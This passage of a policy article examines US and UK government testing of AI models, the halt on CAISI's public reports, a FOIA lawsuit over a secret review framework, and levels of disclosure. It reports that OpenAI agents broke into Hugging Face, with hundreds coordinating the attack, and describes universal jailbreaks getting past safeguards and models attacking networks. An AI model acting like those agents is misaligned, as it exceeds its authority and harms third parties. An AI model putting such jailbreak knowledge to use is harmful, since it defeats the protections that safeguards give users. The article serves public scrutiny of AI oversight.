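| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | No |
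| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them |
| Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% | Yes |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% | Yes |

The gap is small in science and mathematics and much wider on the first three tests, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own report.

To get one overall rating for each model, CAISI used a method that examiners developed for comparing students. It assumes that model i has an ability θᵢ, that task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and that the chance of success is:

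P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted its results, and rescaled the abilities to make them easier to read. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek 800, each give or take 28 points. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so a gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

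CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set up the model properly. It also noted that the 32% figure for hacking was an estimate from only some of the tasks. Anyone can download the model and repeat much of the work to check CAISI's results.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST has not published a list of them, but it had released at least three as public reports under CAISI's name: the two on DeepSeek and *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In late 2024, under its earlier name, the centre published results from tests it ran jointly with UK AISI on two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It reported that publicly available jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, and Anthropic kept the model on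 sale.

If the total of 40 goes back that far, the centre had published about one in eight of its evaluations. This is a rough estimate, because one report can cover several models and NIST hasn't explained what it counts as an evaluation.

### UK AISI's trends report

In December 2025, UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing more than 30 models. The institute reported trends across models instead of a verdict on each one. By 2025, models completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from around 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete some tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience.

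The institute found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, in every system it tested, but they were becoming harder to find. Experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

| Part of the finding | CAISI on DeepSeek, September 2025 | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | UK AISI's trends report |
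|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Named | Named, with its settings | Not identified |
| Scores | For each model | For each model, with a margin of error on the overall rating | Mostly averages and trends |
| Test items | Some private | Some private | Mostly private |
| Official danger threshold | None | None | None |
| Safeguard weakness | How often a common jailbreak worked | Not covered | How long experts took to find a jailbreak |

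Legislators can learn a lot from the British report, because a law has to deal with next year's models as well as today's, but a hospital choosing a chatbot can't tell whether it is buying the ten-minute model or the seven-hour one. The makers of the two models presumably know which is theirs, but outside researchers can't check either figure.

The institute has a practical reason to leave out names. It tests models under voluntary arrangements, and a developer it had embarrassed might refuse access next time. CAISI didn't have that problem with DeepSeek, since it could download the weights without asking.

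UK AISI publishes findings about named models when the developer cooperates, as it did in October with its investigation of Mythos 5. Developers also publish some of its findings. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found nothing new, or its findings may have stayed private.

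### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article, which relied on unnamed sources. Concern was growing at the time that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons.

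The Journal's sources also described a turf war, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. This dispute may explain the pause just as well as security concerns do. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The month before, the Commerce Department had removed without explanation a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer.

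Senator Budd, a Republican like the president, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role and asked only that the administration let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would not require releasing classified results.

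### Publication since the halt

Three weeks later, CAISI published another report on a Chinese model, though there is no evidence that Budd's letter prompted it. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, but NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it was released, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old.

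The 21-page report also contains scores for American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, GPT-5.5 earned 41% and Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, earned 57%. CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off. The government published these scores about five weeks after the Journal described a halt linked partly to fears about Mythos.

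Other parts of the report disclose less. CAISI withheld its questions on sensitive biology and the 30 malicious cyber requests it used to test safeguards. It scored the biology answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy. Readers therefore learn that GLM-5.2 answered more of the biology questions than the American models did, but not whether its answers would work.

On 23 July CAISI released a report on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it had tested with UK AISI. NIST (2026) reported that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and directed it to attack. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models succeeded in six and seven. NIST cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders and deliberately included a way in.

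Khanna (2026), a Democratic House member, asked the Commerce Department in August why officials had blocked CAISI's reports. He also complained that CAISI refused to publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content. CAISI's two 2025 reports measured how far Chinese models repeated Communist Party narratives, but its May 2026 report on DeepSeek and its report on GLM-5.2 did not. Such findings seem unlikely to help an attacker, so if CAISI has them, it is probably withholding them for diplomatic or political reasons.

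Publication has resumed only in part, since no public report from this period is devoted to an American model. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before Anthropic took it offline in June, but the public has only Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of the model's safeguards.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The administration has also kept the rules of its testing programme secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not even say who had seen the voluntary framework. An official acknowledged it was unclassified, but reportedly added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

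On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request federal records. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the group wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the criteria for giving or refusing access to models, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The group also asked the agencies to list anything they withheld, with reasons, and to describe how much of each document was secret (Protect Democracy, 2026).

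The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would force them to move faster. A state senator was among the supporters who filed statements, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

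The White House science office soon released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of interest blacked out. He learned little except that the president's science adviser and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The two sides also reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But on 30 October the cyber director's office wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the index that came with it.

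| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 covers records properly classified under an executive order. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the framework later. The 2009 secrecy order allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if the agency's head, deputy head or senior secrecy official takes part personally or directs the decision.

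The letter reportedly warns of "grave damage to national security", a phrase that matches the definition of neither Secret nor Top Secret. If the draft was classified, the people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google who had already read it needed clearances. Even so, the national security claim may be the hardest to defeat, because judges usually defer to a sworn explanation of why disclosure would be dangerous.

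Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The statute in this case is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government. The act seems a poor fit for the framework, a procedure the government wrote itself, though parts of it might repeat what a company submitted.

Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. The government says it applies here because the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists. This is a reasonable argument for protecting a company's full customer list, but a weaker one for protecting the names that officials approved, since the approval was the government's own decision and gave those organisations an advantage over their competitors.

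Exemption 5 protects internal government communications that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The letter cites the privileges for legal advice, presidential communications and deliberations before a decision. The draft executive order probably qualifies, because the index describes discussions with Justice Department lawyers. But it is the only record the government identified as covering the legal authority for its programme, so withholding it leaves the public with no explanation of that authority.

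The finished framework is harder to withhold, because the deliberative privilege doesn't normally cover a policy once officials have adopted it. The presidential privilege can cover an adopted policy, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected it for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely within the government. Sharing the framework with AI companies should further weaken a claim of presidential privilege.

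The government needs only one valid exemption for each passage it withholds, but FOIA requires it to release any part it can reasonably separate from the rest. According to the letter, no such part exists, which is hard to believe of seven pages on how a voluntary programme works. A judge could read the pages privately in a few minutes, but as of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions in the court documents it reviewed.

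### Arguments for secrecy and disclosure

Secrecy is much easier to justify for the tests than for the rules. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmarks but sees none for hiding how the programme works. According to the same article, the administration defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework was still changing. The second reason is weak because agencies routinely publish rules that they later change.

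Officials have good reason to worry that developers will game a test. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked much closer to the American models on the tests its developer chose to report than on CAISI's private ones. The gap shows why testers want questions that developers haven't seen, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public ones. Secret questions also make a published threshold harder to exploit.

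Published results can also help attackers. A criminal who reads about Kimi K3 learns that a free model can sometimes break into a small company's network. CAISI published that finding anyway, presumably because criminals could download the model and find out for themselves, while small companies needed the warning. The case for withholding results is stronger for an American model's scores with safeguards off, which could make the model a target for theft, but the GLM-5.2 report already includes such scores for Mythos Preview.

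Outsiders can catch mistakes if they know how testers ran a model. Z.ai recommends a particular prompt for mathematics problems, and CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. If testers had missed the prompt and published their settings, Z.ai or an independent researcher could have pointed out the error within days. If the report had been classified, nobody outside the government could have corrected it, and the wrong score might have decided whether the model was judged to be above a threshold.

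Secret rules also favour the companies that have seen them. A start-up that hasn't seen them can't prepare for the review, and a company left off the list of trusted partners can't find out why. Protect Democracy adds that two leading developers were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Their investors would presumably want to know on what grounds the government can delay a product.

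On 9 September, 28 organisations on the left and right sent President Trump a letter that was mainly about trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led it with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included Public Citizen, the Center for American Progress, and two groups that usually argue for less regulation, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. The organisations warned that a confidential process would erode public confidence, disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and leave Congress writing AI law without knowing how the existing system works.

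The letter accepts that officials may need to withhold parts of the framework. It asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, not for the results of classified tests. Groups that disagree about how much to regulate AI could sign it because they all wanted to know what the rules were. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

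AI companies have sometimes disclosed much more about their own failures. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups invited by OpenAI, published their own analysis the same day. According to Protect Democracy, the two groups used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how some 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack, had coordinated. All this took roughly six weeks. OpenAI had no state secrets to protect and could choose whom to invite, but the case shows that outsiders can examine a serious cyber incident in detail and publish quickly.

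### Independent assessors

Some errors will be visible only in the classified evidence, so somebody with access has to look for them. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to act as assessors. For the invented Alder 4 test, their staff could read all 60 secret tasks, rerun some and check the scoring. They could then tell the public whether the test supported the verdict, without publishing any of the tasks.

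The public would still have to trust the assessors. Research centres that don't depend on developers for money depend on the government, so a centre might worry about losing its next contract if it contradicted the NSA. Fixed funding and the right to publish a disagreement in general terms would help. If the agency could edit the assessors' statement, the statement would give the public little more assurance than the agency's own press release.

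Private auditors are another possibility. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from the House members who lead the FRONTIER Act, would have had CAISI license and oversee organisations that audit developers. According to Transformer, the largest developers would have needed a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow its recommendations. That makes it more important to publish the recommendations, because customers and investors need to see them before they can press a company to follow them.

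### Four levels of disclosure

A 2026 paper on embedded assessments, in which outside assessors work inside a developer, describes four levels of public disclosure. Officials could apply the same levels to classified tests.

| Level | What the public might read about Alder 4 | A real case at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | CAISI's test of Fable before the June shutdown |
| A statement that a review occurred | "Government testers examined Alder 4 before its release." | NIST's announcement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations |
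| A summary | "Safeguards stopped most attempts but not all, and testing was limited." | UK AISI's trends report |
| A detailed report | The methods, rough scores, length of testing and the developer's response, without the secret tasks | CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 |

Stating only that a review occurred can do harm, because a developer could advertise it and many customers would take "examined" to mean "approved". Alder 4's safeguards let through four of 60 attacks, but the statement would be just as true if they had let through all 60. The summary corrects that impression and reveals very little more classified information than the statement does.

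Officials should choose how much detail to publish before they see the results. If they publish a summary when a model does well and only a bare statement when it does badly, careful readers will soon work out that a bare statement means a bad result, while less careful readers will assume that all is well. If every covered model gets a summary, readers can't infer the result from the format.

The paper also bars anyone from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. For Alder 4, officials could temporarily remove the sentence about uploaded files, because it describes a working jailbreak. They couldn't remove the fact that one team had only five days to attack the filter just because it makes the NSA look careless, or the fact that some attacks succeeded just because the developer would lose customers.

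Like the 2009 order's ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment, this rule is hard to enforce because it depends on motive. A partial check is to ask whether the agency would have kept the line if the result had been good. An agency that would publish "no attacks succeeded" needs a security reason for cutting "four attacks succeeded". Sometimes it will have one, since only the second sentence encourages an attacker to keep trying. An assessor who has read both the full and public versions could judge that reason and state publicly whether the cuts make the model look safer.
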